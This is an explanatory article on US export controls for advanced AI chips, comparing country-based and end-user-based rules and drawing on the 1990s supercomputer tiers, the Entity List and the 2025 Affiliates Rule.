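# Export controls on AI technology: restricting by end user or by country

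## What an export control can depend on

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technical information may cross a border. Governments first applied them to weapons and later extended them to dual-use items, which are commercial products that also have military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run large AI models, mainly to limit what China's military can do with such models. American rules matter most in this trade because almost every advanced AI chip is made with American software or machinery, wherever the factory is. Other governments also control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, but most have fewer legal tools for doing so.

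Every export control depends on some fact about a sale that requires the seller to ask permission first. That fact can be the country the goods go to, or something about the buyer and the buyer's plans.

Suppose a manufacturer in Taiwan sells a hundred AI servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, to a data center in Malaysia. A Singapore company owns and runs the data center. Its main customer is a Chinese internet company, which will rent the servers and use them remotely from Beijing to train a language model. Nothing physical goes to China. The sale counts as a sale to Malaysia under a rule about destinations, to Singapore under a rule about owners, and to China under a rule about users.

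The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls dual-use exports under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *Steps for Using the EAR* tells exporters to begin with five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does (for instance, helping a weapons programme with finance or freight). The list dates from 1996 and has no separate item for who owns the recipient, although ownership has since become one of the most important facts for AI chips.

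### Geography and risk

Whether a *geography-based control* applies depends on the country an item goes to. A *risk-based control* depends instead on features of the transaction, chiefly the end user (the person or organisation that ultimately uses the item), the end use, the quantity and the safeguards.

A blacklist of named companies is only one kind of risk-based rule. In the Malaysian sale, a risk-based rule could depend on whether the Chinese customer works for the army, or on whether it trains a large model or only recommends videos. The rule could apply to a sale of eight hundred chips but not to a sale of eight. It could also allow the sale if the operator checks its customers' identities and admits inspectors.

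Controls also use countries as a proxy for risk, which in practice blurs the distinction between restricting by country and by end user. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau's reason was "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", diversion being the movement of a lawfully sold item to a user or place that the rules forbid. The rule exempts buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that someone files reports on the sales, so even its country-based requirement depends partly on who the buyer is.

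A country test is easy to apply because the exporter can read the country off the shipping papers. A test of users and owners requires an investigation, and BIS now expects chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers to look into their customers' direct and indirect ownership. But a country test is blunt, since a Malaysian university and a smuggler's front company in Kuala Lumpur face the same requirement, while a front company in an unlisted country faces none.

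A control's complexity can burden the firms that must follow it. After the October 2022 chip rule, one commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that smaller firms would "over-comply" by giving up lawful trade. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS disagreed that only specialists could understand the rule, but simplified the definition of the controlled chips anyway.

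Not every government has the legal power to restrict exports by country, by named end user and by end use. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares the powers of the main chip-producing countries. Most American allies built their systems on multilateral agreements about weapons of mass destruction, and the broadest of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, rules out controls directed against any single state. The European Union has no export control list of forbidden end users, so it has to use sanctions law to target a particular company. Japan has such a list, but it covers only parties involved with weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. China, by contrast, has passed laws since 2020 that let it restrict exports on all three grounds, several of them close copies of American ones.

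### The statute and the regulations

The American system is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that the act gives the Commerce Department authority over items with both civilian uses and military, terrorism, weapons-of-mass-destruction or law-enforcement uses. The State Department controls weapons themselves under a different statute, and the Treasury handles financial sanctions. Congress wrote the 2018 act broadly, with emerging technologies and China in mind, and left the choice of what triggers a control almost entirely to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

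BIS can also change that choice quickly. Steinfeld notes in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that the act frees the bureau from most of the procedures that bind other US agencies, including the duty to publish a proposal and take comments before acting. BIS hears appeals against its own licence denials, and courts tend to defer to it on national security. The November 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, with comments to follow. BIS defended this speed a year after the 2022 rule, arguing that Chinese buyers would have stockpiled if it had given them six months' notice.

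An exporter starts with the regulations' Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number. Advanced AI chips are classified as 3A090, and computers containing them mostly as 4A090 or a related number. For most items, the exporter then checks the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons for control, where an X means that the sale needs a licence. For AI chips, BIS instead lists the destinations directly in the regulations, usually by *country group*. The most important group for these chips is D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Macau is outside the group, so the chip rules name it separately.

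Beyond the item and its destination, a second set of prohibitions concerns the buyer and the activity. These apply to everything within American jurisdiction, including goods too ordinary for the control list. An exporter who finds no X on the chart still has to check whether the buyer is on the Entity List (BIS's list of named foreign parties) or plans a forbidden use. Another control applies even when no American goods are involved. According to CSIS, BIS told American citizens and companies in October 2022 that they needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, whatever equipment the factory used.

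A *licence exception* lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the sale meets certain conditions. According to BIS's instructions, these exceptions are often available when the licence requirement comes from the control list and a country, but generally not when it comes from the end user or end use.

### Measuring the chip

Before any of these tests, somebody has to decide which chips count as advanced. BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

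TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a raw operation count would depend on the precision chosen. Multiplying by the bit length largely removes that effect. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations, so the result is the same. Where results differ between bit lengths, the highest is used.

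The speed has to be the "dense" speed, which assumes that the chip works through every number in a calculation. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, for calculations where the chip can skip many of the zeros. This is twice the dense speed, so using it by mistake would put the H100 at over 31,000.

Under the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, licence applicants add together the TPP of each chip. The Malaysian order contains 800 chips, so its aggregate TPP is about 12.7 million. A rule can therefore set one limit on the power of a single chip and another on the size of a whole installation. However, TPP leaves out memory, and memory speed matters a good deal when a model is running. When BIS eased its treatment of some chips in January 2026, it capped both TPP, at 21,000, and the rate at which data moves between chip and memory.

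### Chips that never touch American soil

American law can apply to the H100s in the example even though a factory in Taiwan made them and another Taiwanese firm put them into servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* describes two main ways that foreign-made goods can fall under American jurisdiction.

One way a foreign product can fall under American jurisdiction is by containing enough controlled American parts. The parts must make up more than 25 percent of the product's value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few states such as Iran and North Korea. For some sensitive items, any amount is enough.

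The other is the *foreign direct product rule*, which is the more important of the two for AI chips. It covers a foreign-made item that is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools, so the rule covers their output even if it contains no American parts. Steinfeld counts eight versions of the rule, most of them written since 2018. Each version pairs a description of the product with a second condition. Some versions apply when the product is going to certain countries, others when it is going to certain companies on the Entity List. The version for advanced computing chips now applies to every destination, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes BIS's decision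 to keep that reach as a major development.

Jurisdiction means only that American rules apply to an item, and for most goods those rules require no licence. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports* (2015) warns that an American item stays under the regulations no matter how many times it is resold.

For this reason the regulations cover two kinds of activity that a customs service would not count as American exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Reexport* definition covers shipments from one foreign country to another, such as the trip from Taiwan to Malaysia. Its *Transfer (in-country)* definition covers a change of end user or end use within a foreign country. If the Singapore company sells fifty servers to a neighbour across the road, that is a transfer. A change in how the servers are used can also be a transfer, even if they stay in their racks.

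### What the seller has to know

The seller of a server can see the delivery address but usually cannot tell what the machine will later be used for. Controls on end users and end uses therefore often apply only where the seller has "knowledge", which legally includes awareness that something is highly probable. Authorities may infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregards or deliberately avoids the facts. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs that a seller should look into before shipping, and added five in its 2023 chip rule.

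A country rule covering Malaysia applies to servers sent there, whatever the seller knows about the customer. Under a knowledge standard, a careful seller deceived by the customer may have broken no rule, even though the chips have been diverted. The standard does give sellers a reason to investigate, but how far they go depends on how likely they think BIS is to look into the sale afterwards.

### Needing a licence and getting one

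When news reports say that the United States has "banned" a chip for some country, two separate rules are usually involved. The *licence requirement* determines which sales need permission, and the *review policy* determines how officials judge the applications. Officials may start from a presumption of approval or denial, or weigh each application case by case. A licence requirement with a presumption of denial is close to a ban, while one with a presumption of approval is mostly paperwork, though it also gives the government a chance to see who is buying.

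The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change which exports need a licence separately from how it reviews applications. Its 2023 rule extended the licence requirement for AI chips to several dozen more countries but set a presumption of approval for most of them, keeping the presumption of denial for Macau, Group D:5 and companies headquartered in either. In January 2026, BIS kept the licence requirement for exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for shipments from the United States that met certain conditions. The presumption of denial remained for chips reaching China from third countries and for the foreign branches of Chinese companies (Federal Register, 2026), so a Chinese company had a better chance of a licence for its offices in Shanghai than for its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur.

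### The headquarters test

That result comes from the *headquarters test*, which treats a company as belonging to the country where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered, wherever it operates. BIS introduced it for AI chips in November 2023. Before then, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in a country outside the controls and have the chips delivered there.

The test is hard to classify as based on either geography or risk. It concerns the buyer, so it belongs with controls on end users, and BIS first wrote it as one. But it ignores what the buyer does. A Chinese toy company's office in Penang fails it, and so does a Chinese missile contractor's. The test again uses a country as a proxy for risk, but now it is the company's home country rather than the goods' destination.

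In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips from the end-user section to a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce that requirement. Exporters began to ask whether the headquarters test had lapsed too, and in May 2026 BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that it had not.

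The table applies three simple rules to the Malaysian sale and to three variations on it. The country rule covers only China. The headquarters test covers whoever takes delivery if they have a Chinese headquarters or parent company.

| Rule | The sale as described | The Singapore company has a Chinese parent | The Singapore company is on a list of named parties | An American company's own data center in Shanghai |
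|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country rule | No licence | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Named-party rule | No licence | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| Headquarters test | No licence | Licence | No licence | No licence |

Each rule covers a different variation of the sale, but none covers the original, in which a Chinese company gets the use of 800 advanced chips. The country rule would cover it if the government added Malaysia to the list, but then every other Malaysian buyer would need a licence too. Without that change, a control that covers the original sale has to depend on the use of the machines.

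Since November 2026 American law has restricted exports by both destination and use. The sale of 800 H100s needs a licence because the servers are going to Malaysia. It also needs one if the seller knows that the data center will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, which takes 758 H100s. Only the requirement based on destination applies if the order shrinks to 700 chips and the operator has no others serving Chinese customers. If all 800 instead go to a data center in Portugal for the same customer, the sale needs a licence only because of how the chips will be used.

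## Supercomputer exports in the 1990s: country tiers with a test of the buyer

In the 1990s, the United States had already combined a country test with a test of the buyer for exports of high-performance computers. From January 1996 it sorted every country into four tiers. In the third tier, it set a stricter limit for military and weapons-related buyers than for civilian ones. Nuclear weapons were a major worry because weapons laboratories use such computers for simulations, which became more important once the United States, Russia and about 140 other countries had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests.

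The rule measured computer performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like TPP, MTOPS measures a theoretical peak, and a machine's speed on a real task may be quite different. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) puts most new desktop computers of 2004 at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

### The four tiers

These are the limits in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The bureau has since become BIS.

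| Tier | Examples | When a sale needed an individual licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia | Never |
| 2 | South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers or uses; above 7,000 for everyone |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Rules varied by country, but amounted to a near-total ban |

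*Export Controls* (1998) is a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress. It lists the six criteria officials used to place countries in tiers: weapons programmes, membership of non-proliferation agreements, the quality of the country's own export controls, relations with the United States, United Nations sanctions and past licensing decisions. The tiers were therefore another use of countries as a proxy for risk.

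The government set the 7,000 limit because it expected computers up to that speed to be on sale almost everywhere within two years. According to *Export Controls*, Johnson's (1997) testimony to a House subcommittee on GAO's behalf, it set the 2,000 limit because it did not want to help military buyers get such machines, even though it might not be able to stop them.

GAO thought the evidence for these numbers was thin. A Stanford University study behind the policy offered no data for its conclusion that slower machines could not be controlled, and officials could not document why they had chosen 2,000. No one had assessed what China or Russia would do with the computers until June 1998, when the Energy Department did so for nuclear weapons. It found that the benefit depended heavily on a country's data from past nuclear tests. China stood to gain the most. Russia would gain less because it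 had already tested so much, and a newcomer could design a crude weapon on a personal computer. By that measure, a fast computer was less useful to a Tier 4 country starting a nuclear programme than to China, which was in Tier 3.

### Leaving the exporter to identify the buyer

Whether a 5,000-MTOPS computer going to a Tier 3 country needed an individual licence depended on the buyer. The exporter could ship it to a bank without one, but not to a missile institute. The exporter also had to work out which kind of buyer it was dealing with.

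This meant that most sales no longer needed a government licence. GAO counted 395 approved licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997. Exporters had to keep records of the end user, the end use and every intermediary for machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more, but the records were poor. Some companies listed a reseller as the end user, and one gave the end use of several machines as "resale".

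The system's best-known failure involved Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. In autumn 1995 two American manufacturers applied for licences to sell them computers. According to press reports that Johnson cited, the companies were IBM and Convex, and the stated purpose was monitoring pollution in groundwater and the atmosphere. The Commerce Department blocked the sales by returning the applications without a decision, saying it knew too little about the end use.

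The laboratories got American computers anyway. IBM's Russian subsidiary sold 17 machines for $2.1 million with the help of two Russian companies (Arms Control Association, 1998). It later pleaded guilty to exporting them to Arzamas-16. The subsidiary admitted that it had reason to believe the computers would be used for nuclear weapons work, according to extracts from the Justice Department's announcement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *IBM Computer Exports Violation* (1998). It paid a fine of $8.5 million, the legal maximum.

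Silicon Graphics, another American manufacturer, sold four systems to Chelyabinsk-70 without a licence and said it had not known the site was nuclear. But the Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* points out that a 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters listed the site's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". The company also pleaded guilty, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reported criminal penalties of $1 million and civil penalties of $182,000.

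These two laboratories should have been among the easiest buyers to recognise. The cases are therefore better evidence that a seller may check little when finding out would end the sale than that end users are hard to identify. They also show that detection was weak, since a more discreet buyer might have escaped notice. The IBM case developed after Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced in January 1997 that his country had the computers and would use them to maintain its nuclear arsenal.

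According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the United States asked for the IBM computers back, but after two years of talks it settled for their transfer to a commercial computing centre in the same town. In November 1997, it did recover a Sun Microsystems computer that a Hong Kong distributor had reportedly sold to a military research institute in Changsha, China.

### Congress requires notice

Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. President Clinton signed it in November 1997 despite two earlier veto threats (Arms Control Association, *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, 1997).

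The act, as set out in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If Commerce or any of these agencies objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. Exporters still judged the buyer first, but officials with access to intelligence could now overrule them.

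Congress also limited the president's freedom to loosen the controls. To raise the notice threshold, the president had to report to Congress on foreign supply, all the military uses of the computers this would exempt, and what those uses would mean for national security. The president also could not remove a recognised nuclear-weapon state outside NATO from Tier 3, so China and Russia had to stay.

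The administration had warned of a "bureaucratic logjam". The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* contrasted that warning with an official's testimony that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week. That estimate proved far too low. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999, or about 16 a week.

The agencies let 828 of those sales go ahead without a licence and objected to 101, and Commerce returned the other nine notices as incomplete. Of the 101 sales that needed a licence because of an objection, Commerce approved 16, denied six and returned 79 applications without a decision. A returned application stopped the sale unless the exporter applied again, and few did. The review therefore blocked about 9 percent of the sales that exporters had put forward as civilian.

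An objection recorded a suspicion, not a finding, so exporters had not necessarily misjudged one buyer in ten. The arms control agency, for instance, objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications buyers because it believed that they had close ties to the army, which an American exporter could hardly have established. Other objections followed from the sanctions on India after its nuclear tests in May 1998. The clearest evidence of a gap in the old system is that nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received high-performance computers without a licence.

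Some exporters got around the problem by offering the same customer a computer below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither notice nor licence.

### Checking computers after delivery

The act also required Commerce to carry out a post-shipment verification, normally a visit by American officials, for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that went to a Tier 3 country. Exporters shipped 390 such computers in the first year. GAO found that Commerce had checked 104, or 27 percent, and had judged all 104 satisfactory. But another check, still unfinished, had found two computers that a distributor had apparently resold to a military user.

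China accounted for 187 of the 286 unchecked machines. It had refused such visits until June 1998, and the agreement it then signed did not cover many of the earlier sales. By January 2002, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the backlog in China had grown to more than 700 checks, and the Chinese government decided when inspectors could come. Some of those 700 machines had become too slow for the controls to apply. A perfect record on the completed checks is therefore weak evidence of compliance, because the country of greatest concern could keep inspectors away.

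Even when inspectors completed a visit, they could confirm that a computer was where it should be but not what it was doing, GAO reported in its 1998 review. Energy Department laboratory staff told GAO that users could easily hide a computer's real work and that the inspectors had no computer training. To verify its use properly, experts would have had to examine the machine's internal data, which GAO called costly and intrusive. Licences could also require inspection of a computer's logs or remote electronic monitoring, but Commerce officials said that they did neither and regarded such monitoring as the exporter's job.

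### How ordinary processors overtook the limits

Meanwhile, computers kept getting faster. The table shows the limits for Tier 2 and for civilian buyers in Tier 3. Its figures come from GAO, McLoughlin and Fergusson, and *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of an official report on export controls.

| Announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 civilian limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
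| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | None (merged into Tier 1) | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | None | 190,000 |

An earlier revision had already raised the limit from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. GAO counted seven revisions since 1993, including that one, and a nearly thousandfold rise in the limit. In 1999 the government raised the lower limit for military buyers to 6,500 MTOPS, and in August 2000 it abolished that limit, leaving a single one for all Tier 3 buyers. The tiers had become a test of country alone, although exporters still needed a licence if they knew that a computer of any speed would be used in a weapons programme. The advance notices ended on 20 March 2001, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

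Clustering was a deeper problem than speed, because the rules applied to each machine separately and a buyer could link many ordinary computers to work on one task. Johnson estimated that Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian weapons laboratory, could combine its new machines into a system of about 9,000 MTOPS, when probably no such laboratory in Russia had previously had a computer above about 3,500.

By 2000, people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts on general sale, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded from this that the whole system was ineffective. It also reported wide agreement that MTOPS was out of date, because the measure depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly data moved from memory or between machines. The government replaced MTOPS with weighted teraflops in 2006. GAO gives the first limit on that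 scale as 0.75.

Clusters were not a perfect substitute, however. They were harder to run than to build, and without a vendor's software, operators had to do much of the work by hand. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a purpose-built machine, while the State Department argued that clustering had made control hopeless. GAO had called the controls ineffective in 2000, but it objected to the 2002 increase partly because countries of concern would be able to buy computers they had struggled to build themselves.

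The case for that increase also rested on a bad forecast. The White House had told Congress that ten companies would be selling 190,000-MTOPS servers by early 2002, but when GAO contacted them, only Unisys was making one. Defense officials said the limit was based on the market and on what they thought they could still control. Computers at or below that limit could meet 98 percent of the American military's computing needs.

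### What carries over to AI chips

BIS returned to worldwide tiers for AI chips in January 2025, and several of the old difficulties remain. The same hardware serves civilian and military users, the seller may be unable to see a Chinese customer's links to the army, and an inspector who counts servers learns little about the programs running on them. Remote use was already a concern in the 1990s, when Commerce instructed visiting officials to ask who had remote access to the computer and why.

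Clustering matters even more for AI, since training a large model normally takes many linked chips. A limit on each machine therefore fails to account for much of the computing power a buyer can assemble. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by setting a threshold for a data center's combined computing power.

The two cases differ most in the supply of hardware. Controlling finished high-performance computers was of limited use because the processors inside them were ordinary commercial products that anyone could buy, and China and India were already building supercomputers around American ones. The cases are similar in that American firms also dominated the market for the finished computers. In 1998 GAO found only three Japanese companies competing with them worldwide, and Japan had similar controls.

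For AI, BIS controls advanced chips, wherever they are made, and the servers that contain them. A buyer who cannot get these chips can still link weaker ones that fall below the limits, as laboratories once linked personal computers. But that buyer cannot find an equivalent to the restricted chip on the open market, whereas customers for a 7,000-MTOPS computer could find one within a few years of the 1996 rule.

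## The Entity List and the 50 percent ownership rule

BIS publishes the names of buyers on the Entity List, so sellers cannot claim ignorance about them. Silicon Graphics did so about a Russian customer in the 1990s, saying it had not known the customer was a nuclear weapons site. The list dates from February 1997 and at first covered only buyers of nuclear concern. BIS later widened it to foreign parties that threaten American national security or foreign policy in other ways. In September 2025 it contained 3,396 parties, according to Kharon (2025), a company that sells data for checking customers.

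BIS added Inspur Group, a Chinese company, to the Entity List in March 2023. Inspur was then the world's third-largest supplier of data-center servers, and its server business depended on chips from American companies, including Nvidia and AMD.

### How a company gets on the list

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members come from the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can list a party that has not broken any law, but it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the party has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

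A majority vote adds a party, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Any one department can therefore keep a company on the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) explains in one sentence that the bureau listed Inspur and five other Chinese parties for acquiring or trying to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation.

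Each entry has its own licence requirement and review policy. Inspur's entry requires a licence for everything subject to American export rules, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. A footnote extends the requirement to many foreign-made goods through a version of the foreign direct product rule. Some other entries are less strict, such as those for three genetics companies in the same notice. Officials judge applications for these companies case by case if the goods are for detecting or treating infectious disease.

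An exporter that ships without a licence to a party on the Entity List breaks the rules even if it was deceived about the buyer, although what it knew affects the penalty. Many controls on end use, by contrast, depend on what the exporter knows.

### Military end users and letters to single companies

BIS also restricts exports to military end users in China and several other countries. Military end users include armed forces and companies whose work supports military uses. BIS publishes a Military End-User List, but the restriction also applies to unlisted buyers that meet the definition, so exporters have to judge whether a buyer meets it.

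The military end-user rule applies only to items under certain classification numbers, whereas the Entity List can cover any item under American jurisdiction, according to *BIS Expands Entity List and MEU List Restrictions to Owned Entities*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick. In July 2024, BIS proposed changes that would align the Military End-User (MEU) List with the Entity List and might merge them.

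With an "is informed" letter, BIS instead tells a particular seller that it needs a licence to send certain items to certain places or customers. The requirement applies from then on. In August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed such a requirement on its A100 and H100 chips for China and Russia, citing the risk of military use. The letter let officials act weeks before they had a general rule ready. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so the government had to notify AMD separately about its competing chip. Letters are also usually private, so other exporters have to guess what they restrict.

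The government's letter to Nvidia was in effect a country rule, because it restricted two products for every buyer in two countries, though the government issued it under a power meant to control dangerous end uses.

### What a name leaves out

Within days of Inspur's listing, its suppliers ran into the Entity List's main weakness. At the time, a listing covered a company's branches in the same country but not its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS had named the parent, Inspur Group, but not its subsidiary Inspur Electronic Information Industry, which had nearly $10 billion in sales in 2021.

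The Inspur subsidiary had the same corporate address as its parent and proposed changing it a few days after the listing, according to *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China's Inspur* (2023), a Reuters story in Free Malaysia Today. AMD asked the government to clarify the rules, and an export lawyer said that many of his clients in the chip industry had paused shipments to Inspur's subsidiaries while they assessed the situation. The Commerce Department called such shipments a "red flag" because the goods might reach the parent, but this did not mean that every sale needed a licence.

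The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took two years to close this gap. In March 2025 it listed six Inspur subsidiaries, including Inspur Electronic Information Industry, for contributing to supercomputers for military use. Inspur Electronic Information Industry's entry in BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) contains eight aliases and 19 addresses. Three of the addresses are number 1036 on what appears to be the same road in Jinan, with the road's name written three different ways.

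A company can also set up a new subsidiary much faster than BIS can list one. Matt Axelrod, who used to run BIS's export enforcement, said in a 2025 Kharon webinar that this frustrated his former colleagues. Officials have to find each new company, assemble the facts, hold a vote and publish a notice.

Lists of names can also include the wrong company. In November 2025 BIS removed a Chinese subsidiary of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor, from the Entity List. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025, in Chinese) reports that BIS also deleted six aliases connected with Arrow from the entry for an unrelated Hong Kong company with almost the same name.

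### The Affiliates Rule

On 29 September 2025, BIS replaced the old test with one based on ownership. Under its Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), Entity List restrictions also apply to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more. Direct and indirect stakes both count, and BIS adds together the stakes of different listed parties. The rule applies in the same way to companies owned by parties on the Military End-User List or under certain Treasury sanctions.

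Suppose two companies on the Entity List, A and B, own 30 and 25 percent of a server maker, C. Together they own 55 percent, so the restrictions also apply to C. C owns 60 percent of a cloud company, D. Because C is now restricted, its whole 60 percent counts, and the restrictions apply to D too.

BIS's ownership calculation "resets" at each level, as Kharon puts it. A company is either restricted or not, and if it is, everything it owns counts in full. BIS therefore does not multiply 55 percent by 60 percent to give A and B a combined 33 percent interest in D, as an investor might.

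Small changes in the shareholdings can therefore have large effects:

| Shareholdings | Restricted share of C | Restricted share of D | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 55% | 60% | C and D |
| B sells 6 points of its stake in C to an unlisted investor | 49% | 0% | Neither |
| C owns only 45% of D | 55% | 45% | C only |
| C owns 45% of D, and A owns another 5% directly | 55% | 50% | C and D |

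C is also subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of its listed owners. If officials review applications to export to A case by case but presume denial for B, they presume denial for C, even though B has the smaller stake.

The committee can exempt a subsidiary that poses little risk of passing goods to its parent, and the subsidiary can request the exemption itself. BIS also issued a general licence for the rule's first two months, which covered many sales to affiliates in allied countries and to certain joint ventures with companies based in those countries or the United States.

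A 50 percent threshold still leaves ways around the rule. Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) notes that the test is based on ownership, not control. A listed company could therefore run another business through a minority stake and friendly directors without bringing it under the rule. BIS treats such ties as a red flag and has invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower. The restrictions pass only downwards, so they don't cover an unlisted parent of a listed company.

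The rule also doesn't cover American companies, whoever owns them. For example, Aivres Systems, a California distributor wholly owned by an Inspur company, could keep buying Nvidia's chips after Inspur was listed in March 2023. An earlier filing had called the distributor Inspur Systems, but the Inspur company's financial report that August called it Aivres Systems.

According to Asia Times, The New York Times found that Aivres shipped advanced technology worth at least $5.6 billion to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers. Nvidia said that it sells only to well-known partners that work with it to comply with export rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur owned 33 percent of Aivres, so the Affiliates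 Rule would not have covered Aivres even if it had been a foreign company.

Aivres may not be an isolated case. In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reported that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers had Chinese owners. There were already questions about who owns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips.

### The cost of tracing owners

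BIS justified the rule by arguing that listed companies could create new foreign companies faster than officials could name them, and use them to deceive exporters. Under an ownership test, the restrictions apply to a new subsidiary from the day it is formed. Had the rule been in force, Inspur Group could not have gained two years by trading through any subsidiary in which it held at least half the shares.

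The rule shifts much of the work of finding those subsidiaries from the government to exporters. Previously, exporters could check a customer's name against the Consolidated Screening List, the government's combined list of restricted parties. BIS acknowledged that this list would no longer be complete, because it omits unlisted affiliates. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of its customer must now work out how much. If it cannot, it must apply for a licence unless an exception is available.

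Estimates of how many companies the rule covers are large but uncertain. WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities, compared with about 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. Its total includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, so the number that could place an order is smaller. Only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold. Kharon found thousands of affiliates in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Most were tied to Russia and China, but hundreds were in places such as the European Union, Britain and Singapore, where exporters might not expect them. Both firms sell the kind of company data that the rule would make exporters buy, which is a reason for some caution about their numbers.

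BIS's estimates for the rule's main provisions add up to about 260 extra licence applications a year, far fewer than these counts might suggest. Both sets of figures can be right because many affiliates never buy American goods. But the number of applications is a poor measure of the rule's cost. An exporter facing a presumption of denial may drop the customer instead of applying, and application counts leave out the cost of checking thousands of harmless customers.

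BIS argued that exporters should already be doing most of these checks, because the Treasury has long used the same 50 percent test for its sanctions. This argument is more convincing for multinationals than for small manufacturers. According to the law firm Troutman (2025), mainly larger international companies had been paying for screening tools with ownership data, and many more would now need them. No such tool has complete data, and a violation does not require knowledge, so an exporter could buy the best tool available, find nothing and still break the rule. Troutman doubted that full compliance would be feasible if BIS punished exporters for such violations.

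The rule was in force for six weeks, which is too short to show how much evasion it would prevent. The general licence also exempted many transactions during that time.

### A truce over company lists

The Affiliates Rule affected China heavily because so many Chinese companies were on the Entity List, though the rule does not single out China. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, Beijing announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The controls also covered some products made outside China. In defending them, China's Ministry of Commerce complained that the American rule affected thousands of Chinese companies. President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff in response.

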